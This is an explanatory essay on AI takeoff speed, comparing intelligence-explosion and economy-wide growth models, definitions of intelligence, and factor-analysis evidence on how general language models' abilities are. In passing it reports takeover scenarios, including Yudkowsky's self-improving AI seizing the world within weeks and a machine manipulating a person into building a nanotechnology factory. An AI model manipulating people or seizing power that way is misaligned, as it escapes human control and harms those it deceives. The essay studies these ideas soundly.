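# Empirical questions about machine intelligence that bear on how AI risk work is prioritised

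## Takeoff models and why priorities depend on them

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Since the 1960s, people who study the long-run risks of AI have argued about how long this period would last, mostly using abstract models and only recently using measurements. A takeoff model is an explicit account of what drives or limits the growth of AI ability, and it implies a takeoff speed, meaning how long takeoff lasts. Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, calls a takeoff of one month fast and one of fifty years slow.

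Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, the field's word for guesses about when AI will reach some level. For example, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) guessed that machines able to take on the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, by which he meant far faster than any science had ever moved. The date was off by decades. But someone can be badly wrong about when such machines will arrive and still be right about how fast science will move afterwards, so the missed date is very weak evidence against the explosive development Good expected.

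Compute means computing hardware, or the amount of calculation people do with it to train AI systems, run them or test ideas for new ones. Training adjusts a system's internal settings, usually using a huge amount of data, until the system performs well. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems, with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, but to study takeoff, researchers would want to measure what all AI systems together can do across all intellectual tasks, and Davidson knew of no straightforward way to do that.

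Long-term AI work addresses the effects AI might have on humanity's whole future. It includes technical alignment, which is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and evaluation and monitoring, which involve testing systems for dangerous abilities and watching how they behave in use. It also includes governance through laws, standards and agreements between states, and work to help society adapt, for example by preparing labour markets and strengthening defences against misuse. How much each kind of work is worth depends partly on how long a takeoff would last.

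### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the best-known argument for a fast takeoff. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit.

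Good's 1962 essay gave a more down-to-earth version of the argument. If we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, we could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. We could then educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it for a larger and far cheaper design. This argument assumes that outstanding ability costs little more than ordinary ability, and that there is no ceiling just above the human level. Both premises are harder to see in the famous version. Good accepted that there might be a ceiling, with machines fantastically useful for retrieving information but uninspired at everything else, though he thought the odds were against it.

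Neither version settles how much ability each round of improvement adds. A smarter designer can do more, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, and if the difficulty grows faster than the ability, the improvements taper off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, made this the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He calls the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking ability to improve its own hardware and algorithms.

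He illustrates it with a nuclear reactor, while insisting that he is not arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6%, came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how much it returns. The same applies to AI, where a system that improves by rewriting its own software has a much shorter cycle than one that has to wait for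 a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky sets out three scenarios on this scale:

- In the "fizzle", with *k* below one, performance grows only with the logarithm of the effort. Each equal step up then costs, say, ten times as much as the last, and self-improvement soon stalls.
- In the "combustion", with *k* slightly above one, AI behaves like the world economy, which has long reinvested its output and has grown roughly exponentially without blowing up.
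- In the "explosion", *k* is well above one and the loop is short.

Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. He argues that people have used the gains from farming, science and computers to improve nearly everything except their own brains, whereas an AI could use such gains to improve its own intelligence. He illustrates the direction of the effect with a deliberately naive calculation. If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and the researchers then run on those computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and computer speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe that result, but he does believe that faster researchers would make computer speed grow faster than the old trend.

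Yudkowsky also thought that evidence could bear on these questions, but the evidence he collected does not clearly support any side. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in playing strength, which looks like diminishing returns. Yet by his figures, the program Deep Rybka 3 rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power, so the gain came from better algorithms. The human cortex is roughly four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans seem to get much more than four times the results. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of growth covers all these cases. He proposed that each side express its position as growth curves and state which past observations would rule out which curves.

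He expected such work to reveal little about timelines: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He saw a reasonable chance of learning something about how steeply AI would improve itself near the human level, and whether early growth would be smooth or jerky. He wanted to know the slope because it determines whether the world has time to react once human-level AI is obvious. His own verdict calls for some caution, because he admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted no explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

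### Growth spread over a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson took the other side, debating Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. MIRI later published the exchange as an ebook. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson expects people to learn to copy human brains into software, after which cheap copies of minds would quickly change the labour market and the whole economy. Yudkowsky gives more weight to a single AI that improves itself until, within perhaps weeks or even hours, it could take over the world.

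The economy-wide view assumes that new tools come from a vast network of firms, researchers and older tools, so any one AI system, even one as able as a person, adds very little to the total. AI would then raise the growth rate gradually as it got cheaper and took on a larger share of the work, and no one project would get far ahead of the rest. The wording of this "combustion" scenario is largely Yudkowsky's. He attributes the rough view to Hanson and notes that Hanson had not confirmed it as fair.

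A takeoff described as "gradual" can still be very fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double in size every one to twelve months. Davidson calculates that the doubling time in 2019 was 19 years. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether growth happens inside one system or across all of them.

Others accept the economy-wide premise but expect a much slower takeoff. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly went to work on better software, they would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy, and would again have to advance the entire economy. Whether intelligence can explode then depends on whether the economy can, and he takes recent trends in economic growth and hardware as some reason for doubt. Yudkowsky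 would reply that all of that history comes from human brains that could not upgrade themselves. They seem to disagree about which past cases resemble the future one, and more history of the same kind probably will not settle the matter.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

A third family of models uses tools from the economics of growth and automation and quantifies every component. The first full example came in 2023, when Tom Davidson published his takeoff model with the funder Open Philanthropy. He measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily take over all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch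 profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it.

Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. If it were 5%, a one-off success such as driverless cars might be enough to reach it, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. He estimated that 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, and in early 2023 he judged AI to be below 1%. His end point, AI that matches professionals at everything, is about where Good's argument begins. His best guess was that getting from there to AI far beyond professionals would take less than a year.

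The model turns on a quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If new algorithms get the same result from a tenth of the calculation, effective compute has gone up tenfold. For the largest training run in the world at any moment,

effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent,

and so its growth rate is the sum of three growth rates. The effective FLOP gap is the distance this quantity has to cover. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.) It is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks and the effective compute needed for 20%. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million seeming plausible.

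That range is very wide because the evidence was thin. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took about 300 times the training compute of its predecessor, GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, a factor of about 100,000. He also considered brain size. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly 5 extra IQ points, and extrapolating from that relationship ("heroically", in his own word) gives a factor nearer 100.

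Takeoff time depends on how much effective compute must grow and how fast it grows. Davidson estimated that without AI speeding up progress, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so growth by a factor of 10,000 would take eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully raised this to about twelve years. He then added AI automation to the model. If AI automates half the tasks in a line of research, people can move to the other half, which at least doubles output. Because AIs would soon far outnumber people, output could rise as much as eightfold under his guess about bottlenecks. Including this feedback shortened takeoff to about five years. When he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, with one run in ten taking 0.8 years or less and one in ten taking more than 12.5.

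The most telling criticism concerns how the model estimates compute requirements between easy and hard tasks. Its code calculates the requirement for every level of automation from two numbers, the requirement for 100% and the size of the gap between 20% and 100%. If someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson assumed, but leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the requirement for automating 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth of what it was. The point at which investors "wake up" to AI, which Davidson places at 6% automation, then arrives about two and a half years sooner. This is an artefact of the formula, since learning that hard tasks need more compute is no reason to expect easy tasks to be automated sooner.

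So the three-year median depends on structure that nobody had measured. The model also has omissions that Davidson lists himself, including training data as a separate input and the delay between developing an AI and deploying it. Relying on the figure would be a mistake. The model is more useful as a list of inputs, because someone who doubts one of them can measure it and see how much the answer changes.

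### Months or decades

If takeoff lasted ten months, about as long as the quick runs just mentioned, even a parliament that noticed on the first day would struggle to draft a bill before it ended. Safety researchers would have hardly any time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, which is when Davidson thinks alignment work does the most good. They would mostly have to use what they had already built. The leading developer might complete the takeoff before anyone caught up, and so gain a great deal of power. If the same change took thirty years, early accidents would have time to alarm people, and regulators would have time to replace bad rules with better ones. The technology would also spread. The world might change so much in that time that detailed early plans would be worth little, which Davidson suggests favours building general influence over making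 specific plans.

Davidson also distinguishes a takeoff in AI capabilities from a takeoff in impact, since the two can happen at different speeds. Regulation or safety concerns could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, or their impact could arrive suddenly after a long delay. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier given slow takeoff a clear test using economic statistics, which is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. But Davidson points out that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do, so a fast takeoff could be over before the statistics gave any warning.

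Earlier evidence would be better, but not everyone expects to find it. Yudkowsky wanted to know what an AI project looks like just before it takes off, and doubted that strong data would be available. In *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, Fisher and Severini (2025) give a more general reason for doubt. They read the prominent debates about AI's future as subjective, philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, more than over the technologies themselves. This seems partly right, since Yudkowsky's list of facts includes a precedent to suit nearly every position, and people do seem to pick the one they like. Still, Davidson thought a definite view about speed was useful in practice because it allows predictions about the systems that come before human-level AI, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong. The question for each model is therefore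 what people should expect to observe before takeoff if that model is right.

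## What "intelligence" means and what each meaning predicts

Yudkowsky, Good and their critics all write about machine "intelligence", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Vinding, who doubts that there can be an intelligence explosion unless the whole economy grows explosively too, separates two meanings. Intelligence 1 is individual cognitive ability, such as memory, reasoning, calculation or planning. Intelligence 2 is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes plenty of Intelligence 1, but it also takes steel, rocket fuel, test stands and thousands of people. A society can therefore gain a great deal of Intelligence 2 without anyone in it thinking any better.

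IQ tests are the usual measure of Intelligence 1 in humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*, for general intelligence. *g* summarises how people differ, so it may not apply to machines.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Vinding's second meaning goes back to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that most describe an individual dealing with an outside situation that they can gain something from and do not fully know in advance. They summarised this by defining intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

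To make this mathematical, they imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. Nearly any game or puzzle fits this format. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can be at most 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

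The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits all four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights determine how much each success counts, and the simplest environments may not resemble the ones in which people develop technology.

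By this measure, Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment, chess, but can't exploit even simple patterns in others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that records which actions brought rewards, picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They don't know where a human would rank, but they say a person's score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information.

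Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the kind of computer used to measure program length.

A bigger difficulty for arguments about takeoff is that the formula doesn't specify what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is an engineer, her cranes and colleagues belong to the environment, and Υ measures how well she decides what to do with them, which is close to Intelligence 1. If the agent is the whole construction firm, the cranes are part of it, and Υ measures something closer to Intelligence 2. Vinding draws the boundary around people and their tools together, but the boundary is narrower in arguments about a single self-improving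 machine, so both sides can cite the same definition.

### Chollet's efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its experience and the knowledge it started with. Leaving out some technicalities, each task contributes

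skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

to the score. Chollet weights each contribution by how valuable the task is, then averages over a stated range of tasks. Built-in knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience counts only relevant information that is new to the system, so a fast learner loses nothing by sitting through repeats. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the solution must go beyond what the training examples and the system's starting state already supply.

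Suppose two programs reach the same skill at the same task, and each starts with built-in knowledge of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.7. Dividing by the sum of built-in knowledge and experience, which is 0.4 for the first program and 0.8 for the second, gives the faster learner twice the score.

Chollet divides by knowledge and experience because developers can use either to raise a program's skill, by writing the answers into it or by giving it endless practice. Given enough recorded play, even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one on file could master a video game. His real-life example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

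He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about using a single scale for all minds. He thinks a measure needs a stated range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range people can meaningfully assess at the moment. Human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

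Good's argument about a machine baby Newton makes more sense under Chollet's definition than under either of Vinding's. A baby Newton can do almost nothing, but he will learn a great deal of physics from a modest education.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. That seems right, and for takeoff, how efficiently a machine learns may matter less than what it can do once it has learned. If a machine could do a chip designer's whole job, the effect on chip design would be much the same whether it had learned from a hundred examples or a hundred million. Efficiency would matter more for how soon the same machine could learn another job.

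### Four hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on the same systems:

| System | Individual cognitive ability | Achieving many goals | Learning new skills efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Far above human at arithmetic, none elsewhere | Almost none alone, though it adds to its user's | None, since it never learns |
| Large company | None apart from its staff's | Very high | Unclear, since it can hire people who already have the skill |
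| Chess engine like Deep Blue | Far above human at chess, none elsewhere | Very low | None, since its makers supplied the knowledge |
| Model that passes exams but can't learn on the job | High, if exam scores mean the same for machines as for people | Good at familiar tasks, poor where it has to discover the rules | None in use; any credit belongs to the training process |

Companies are an awkward case for the definition by goals. Chollet observes that companies and markets achieve goals in many settings and adapt to change, yet people don't call them intelligent. He thinks this is because they aren't human-like enough. Another explanation is that people usually mean Intelligence 1 by the word. A company with ten thousand engineers is already far better at designing machines than any one human. If surpassing every individual were enough to set off an intelligence explosion, IBM would have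 done it decades ago. A defender of the explosion argument could answer that IBM can't copy its best engineers overnight. That is true, but it makes the argument depend on easy copying at least as much as on superior thought.

Test scores can mislead, as with the model that passes exams. A person who passes a law exam can usually also sense how people in a room are reacting, notice a missing document and improve over the first year in the job. A machine may pass without having these other abilities. Legg and Hutter warn that a bundle of special-purpose routines could earn a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless outside the test. Chollet would call the exam-passing model a skill program, his term for the finished product of learning, and would look for intelligence in the process that produced it. He allows that a skill program can adapt somewhat within a task by using working memory,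 so a model's inability to learn on the job is a matter of degree.

A model that does not learn on the job might still help drive a takeoff. If a developer trains a new model every few months, and the current model does useful research for the next, the developer and its models together learn on the job even though no single model does.

### The explosion argument, premise by premise

In its shortest form, the argument for an intelligence explosion runs:

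1. Cognitive ability is the main limit on technical progress.
2. Machines will come to exceed human cognitive ability.
3. So technical progress will explode.

The argument works only if "cognitive ability" means the same thing throughout. If it means Intelligence 1, the second premise looks fairly safe. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago and at chess in 1997, and there is no known reason they couldn't surpass people at the rest. But the first premise is then the bold empirical claim that a shortage of good thinking limits progress more than a shortage of instruments, factories or energy does.

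If "intelligence" means Intelligence 2, the first premise is nearly true by definition, because technical progress is one of the goals it covers. The second premise is then the harder one to establish, because machines would have to exceed what people can achieve with all their laboratories, mines and power stations, and no test score could show that they do. The argument is most persuasive to a reader who takes the word to mean "the ability to get things done" in premise 1 and "the ability to do mental tasks well" in premise 2.

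Good's version relies on the same shift in meaning. His ultraintelligent machine has superhuman Intelligence 1 and could probably design better machines. But a design can't improve anything until people build and test it, and for physical machines this takes more than intellectual activity.

One way to repair the argument is to add that enough Intelligence 1 will produce Intelligence 2, since a clever enough machine could earn money, hire people and persuade them to lend it their laboratories. Yudkowsky seems to believe something like this. He has defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, which is close to Intelligence 2, yet some of his scenarios start with a machine that has hardly any physical means and manipulates someone into building a nanotechnology factory with existing equipment. If he is confident that good enough thinking leads to everything else, he has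 little reason to distinguish the two meanings. He may be right, but the argument depends mostly on this belief, and evidence that machines think well isn't evidence for it.

Even if the meaning of "intelligence" stays fixed, calling thinking "the main limit" on technical progress is also too vague to support the claim that progress "explodes" when machines do the thinking. The speedup depends on how much time the rest of the work takes. Suppose that thinking takes up 80% of the time behind a typical technical advance, and building and testing take the other 20%. If machines made the thinking instantaneous, advances would come only five times as fast, because building and testing would take as long as before. If thinking took up 99% of the time, they would come a hundred times as fast. Better thinking might also find ways to build and test less, which would raise both figures.

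### Vinding's two models

Vinding describes two simple pictures of how intelligence develops. He places them at opposite ends of a spectrum and does not think that either matches anyone's views exactly. They give different answers to three questions:

- How large a part of the ability to achieve goals is individual cognition? Model 1 says very large, and Model 2 says rather modest.
- How far does human cognition limit economic and technical growth? In Model 1 it is by far the main bottleneck, meaning an input whose slow growth holds back progress however much the other inputs grow. In Model 2 it is one significant bottleneck among many.
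- How suddenly will machines surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth? In Model 1 this takes perhaps months or weeks, and in Model 2 it takes many decades or even centuries.

In Model 1, people do the thinking that drives progress, supported by their tools. Once AI systems surpass people at enough mental abilities, an intelligence explosion follows and the economy doubles every few months or weeks. In Model 2, the economy as a whole improves itself. This was already happening in 1500, across the whole toolset, and AI continues it roughly along existing trends.

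Vinding places Good and Yudkowsky near Model 1 and Chollet near Model 2. Hanson is hard to place because he expects growth to be fast but economy-wide. Vinding favours Model 2, and he gives less than a 20% chance that self-improving AI will lead to an economy that doubles in under a year. He still thinks Model 2 has serious risks of its own, but under it he would focus less on the design of individual AI systems and more on institutions, norms and values.

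Someone who believes Model 1 would track the share of human mental abilities that machines have surpassed, and would expect growth to jump once that share was high enough. Someone who believes Model 2 would track the share of technical progress that already depends on machines, and would expect no jump in growth as that share gradually rose. Chollet's definition suggests a third measurement, which is how much data and practice a system needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If that amount stays large, developers will probably have to automate work one job at a time. If it falls to human levels, machines could move into many kinds of work at once.

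Vinding thinks the answers to his three questions tend to go together, but someone could accept all three Model 2 answers and still expect explosive growth. Suppose machines overtake people slowly, task by task, until firms can add workers by building machines instead of waiting for people to grow up. More output then pays for more machine workers, and these produce more ideas, which raise output again. This loop depends on the number of workers and doesn't require any of them to be exceptionally intelligent.

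Vinding doubts that hardware and energy could keep up with such a loop. He points out that the number of industrial robots has been growing by roughly 12% a year. If robots became the main workforce, their numbers kept growing at that rate, and each one contributed less new knowledge than the last, total growth would stay below 12%. That follows from the assumptions, but the 12% comes from machines that mostly can't do a person's whole job, and a technology's growth rate while it is still worse than the alternative is a poor guide to its growth afterwards.

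### Twenty thousand years of the same brain

Vinding's best-known evidence for Model 2 is historical. Human brains don't seem to have become bigger or more advanced over the past 20,000 years, and some groups who lived before then may have had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Tools and culture have changed enormously over the same period. By the estimates he uses, output per person in 1500 was only about 50% higher than in 20,000 BC, and by 1950 it was more than ten times higher than in 1500. Better brains can't explain that growth, so he credits tools and accumulated culture. He adds that computers have beaten people at calculation and memory for decades without any explosion, while economic growth rates have if anything fallen.

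This history shows that growth can speed up enormously while individual brains stay the same, but Yudkowsky's objection still stands because none of those brains could upgrade itself. The total amount of thinking also increased, since the world had more than five times as many people in 1950 as in 1500, and the population has roughly tripled since. Because the number of minds grew along with the tools, their effects are hard to separate. A supporter of Model 1 could fairly say that AI would add minds much faster than births ever did.

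The best reply to the point about computers is that no past tool replaced the researcher. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to choose the problem, set it up and interpret the result. As long as some necessary steps need a person, the number of people limits how much research gets done, however fast the other steps go. That number is hard to increase quickly, even with more money, because a new researcher takes about twenty years to raise and train, and then works perhaps eight hours a day. Machines that could do every step would escape these limits, since anyone with enough hardware could run more copies. If this is right, both models predict decades of superhuman calculation without an explosion, so those decades are very little evidence for one model over the other.

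Vinding answers that neither machines nor people work independently. Machines have been taking over necessary steps for centuries, and he sees no reason to expect the remaining steps to be different. He also thinks that progress in making hardware depends largely on the hardware already available, so better planning or code would not speed it up by much. The hardware point is his strongest, because people can check it by looking at what delays a new chip. His point about gradual replacement is weaker, because output stays tied to the number of researchers when a tool does 90% of their work, but not when it does all of it.

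The reply makes Model 1 harder to confirm early. If explosive growth can't start until no human steps remain, the economy may look quite ordinary until shortly before it happens. Supporters of Model 1 would then have to look for early evidence in research itself, at how much of the work machines can finish without help, rather than in the economy.

### One intelligence or many

People also disagree about whether intelligence is a single thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a range of positions between two extremes. Intelligence realists believe there is one universal capacity that science can discover, and that systems can meaningfully be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists believe there are many capacities, each tied to the setting in which it developed,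 with no common standard for ranking them. Someone with an intermediate position might believe in a single capacity but still test each field separately, because nobody has a workable universal test.

One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking distance and direction. The same method would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. A realist says that ants and people have different approximate solutions to one problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist says that the single problem exists only in the researcher's mind. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that pluralism has an awkward consequence. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

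A researcher's view of intelligence affects what they count as evidence. AI models improve along regular curves, called scaling laws, as developers add compute, data and size. To a realist, steady improvement across many tasks suggests that models are converging on general intelligence, while to a pluralist it shows that developers have got better at optimising for the tests they chose. When a larger model suddenly shows a new ability, a realist may see a real leap in reasoning, but a pluralist suspects that the test's pass mark has made gradual progress look abrupt.

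Researchers are similarly divided over what a model's failures mean. Some who saw early general intelligence in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, attributed its weaknesses in planning to missing components that engineers could add. Pluralists tend to see such failures as signs that the model works fundamentally differently from a human mind. Later models can help settle the question, because if those with a similar design plan well, the weakness was not fundamental.

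The positions also lead to different priorities. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists see superintelligence as the main danger, look for general alignment methods and tend to favour rules based on how capable a model is. Pluralists give more weight to harms in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal justice, and prefer separate rules for each use. Many researchers worry about both superintelligence and these more specific harms.

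The classification is useful, but it is based on published work rather than a survey of researchers' beliefs, and some cases fit it poorly. It counts the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test his definition, as a realist benchmark, even though Chollet calls universal intelligence an unsound goal and insists on a human frame of reference. Realism and pluralism also don't correspond exactly to Vinding's two models. A realist could believe that slow chip factories will delay takeoff for decades, while a pluralist could believe that a machine with a thousand separate skills, and nothing that counts as general intelligence, will soon do everything an AI researcher does.

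At least part of this dispute can be tested. If a single capacity underlies many different tasks, systems that improve at some of them should also improve at others they weren't trained on. If there are only separate skills, such gains should be small or absent.

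## Whether machine ability is general or a collection of skills

Generality is the degree to which a system's abilities rise and fall together across unlike tasks, including tasks it was not trained on. Researchers can test for it in three ways. They can check whether the models that do best on one kind of test also do best on very different kinds. They can give a model an unfamiliar task and see whether its skill transfers. Or they can look for large gaps in what a model can do across the range of human abilities.

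A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Pupils who are coached separately in each of their subjects will get good marks in all of them, but they may still do badly in an exam on a subject nobody taught them.

### Looking for a common factor

Psychologists found *g* with factor analysis, which takes a table of test scores and looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for most of the differences. Here are four invented models and three invented tests:

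| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Birch | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Cedar | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Elm | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. The next step is to measure how each pair of tests correlates, where 1 means that the two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Maths correlates at 0.8 with both coding and law, while coding and law correlate at only 0.4. The analyst then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that best separates the models. Here that sum gives maths slightly more weight than the other two tests, and it accounts for 78% of the variance, the statistician's measure of how much scores differ. One number per model therefore reproduces most of the table, though it misses the fact that Birch is relatively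 good at coding and bad at law. If the tests had nothing in common, the best sum would account for only a third. (Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Researchers have used both on AI models.)

The first attempts with real language models disagreed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one dominant factor and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).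 The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the lack of a comprehensive set of tests for AI, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a similar analysis in 2025, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Two more followed in 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes one, and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute presented the other in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

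| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance behind the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | The HELM collection | 33% of the shared variance, with two other factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
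| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first factor accounts for a larger share by default when there are fewer tests. With five unrelated tests it would account for a fifth of the variance, and with ten, a tenth. Still, all five studies found that scores on different tests largely move together. In people, the first factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, so on these figures language models' abilities look more unified than people's.

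Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call their factor "intelligence". By Krakauer's account, they concluded that it looked more like achievement, a stock of learned knowledge and skills, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one factor accounts for most of the differences, a single score per model should lose little. This is the idea behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI was computing from 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

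score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point.

For example, on their original scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, has 2.65. WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, which barely separates them. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 would score 4%.

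A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlap between the benchmarks makes the missing scores less of a problem. An old model and a new one that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if each shares benchmarks with a third model, so the index can continue after individual benchmarks become too easy. The zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

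The formula gives each model a single capability value, so Epoch could compute an index whether or not machine ability is general. Evidence of generality has to come from how well the formula fits the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

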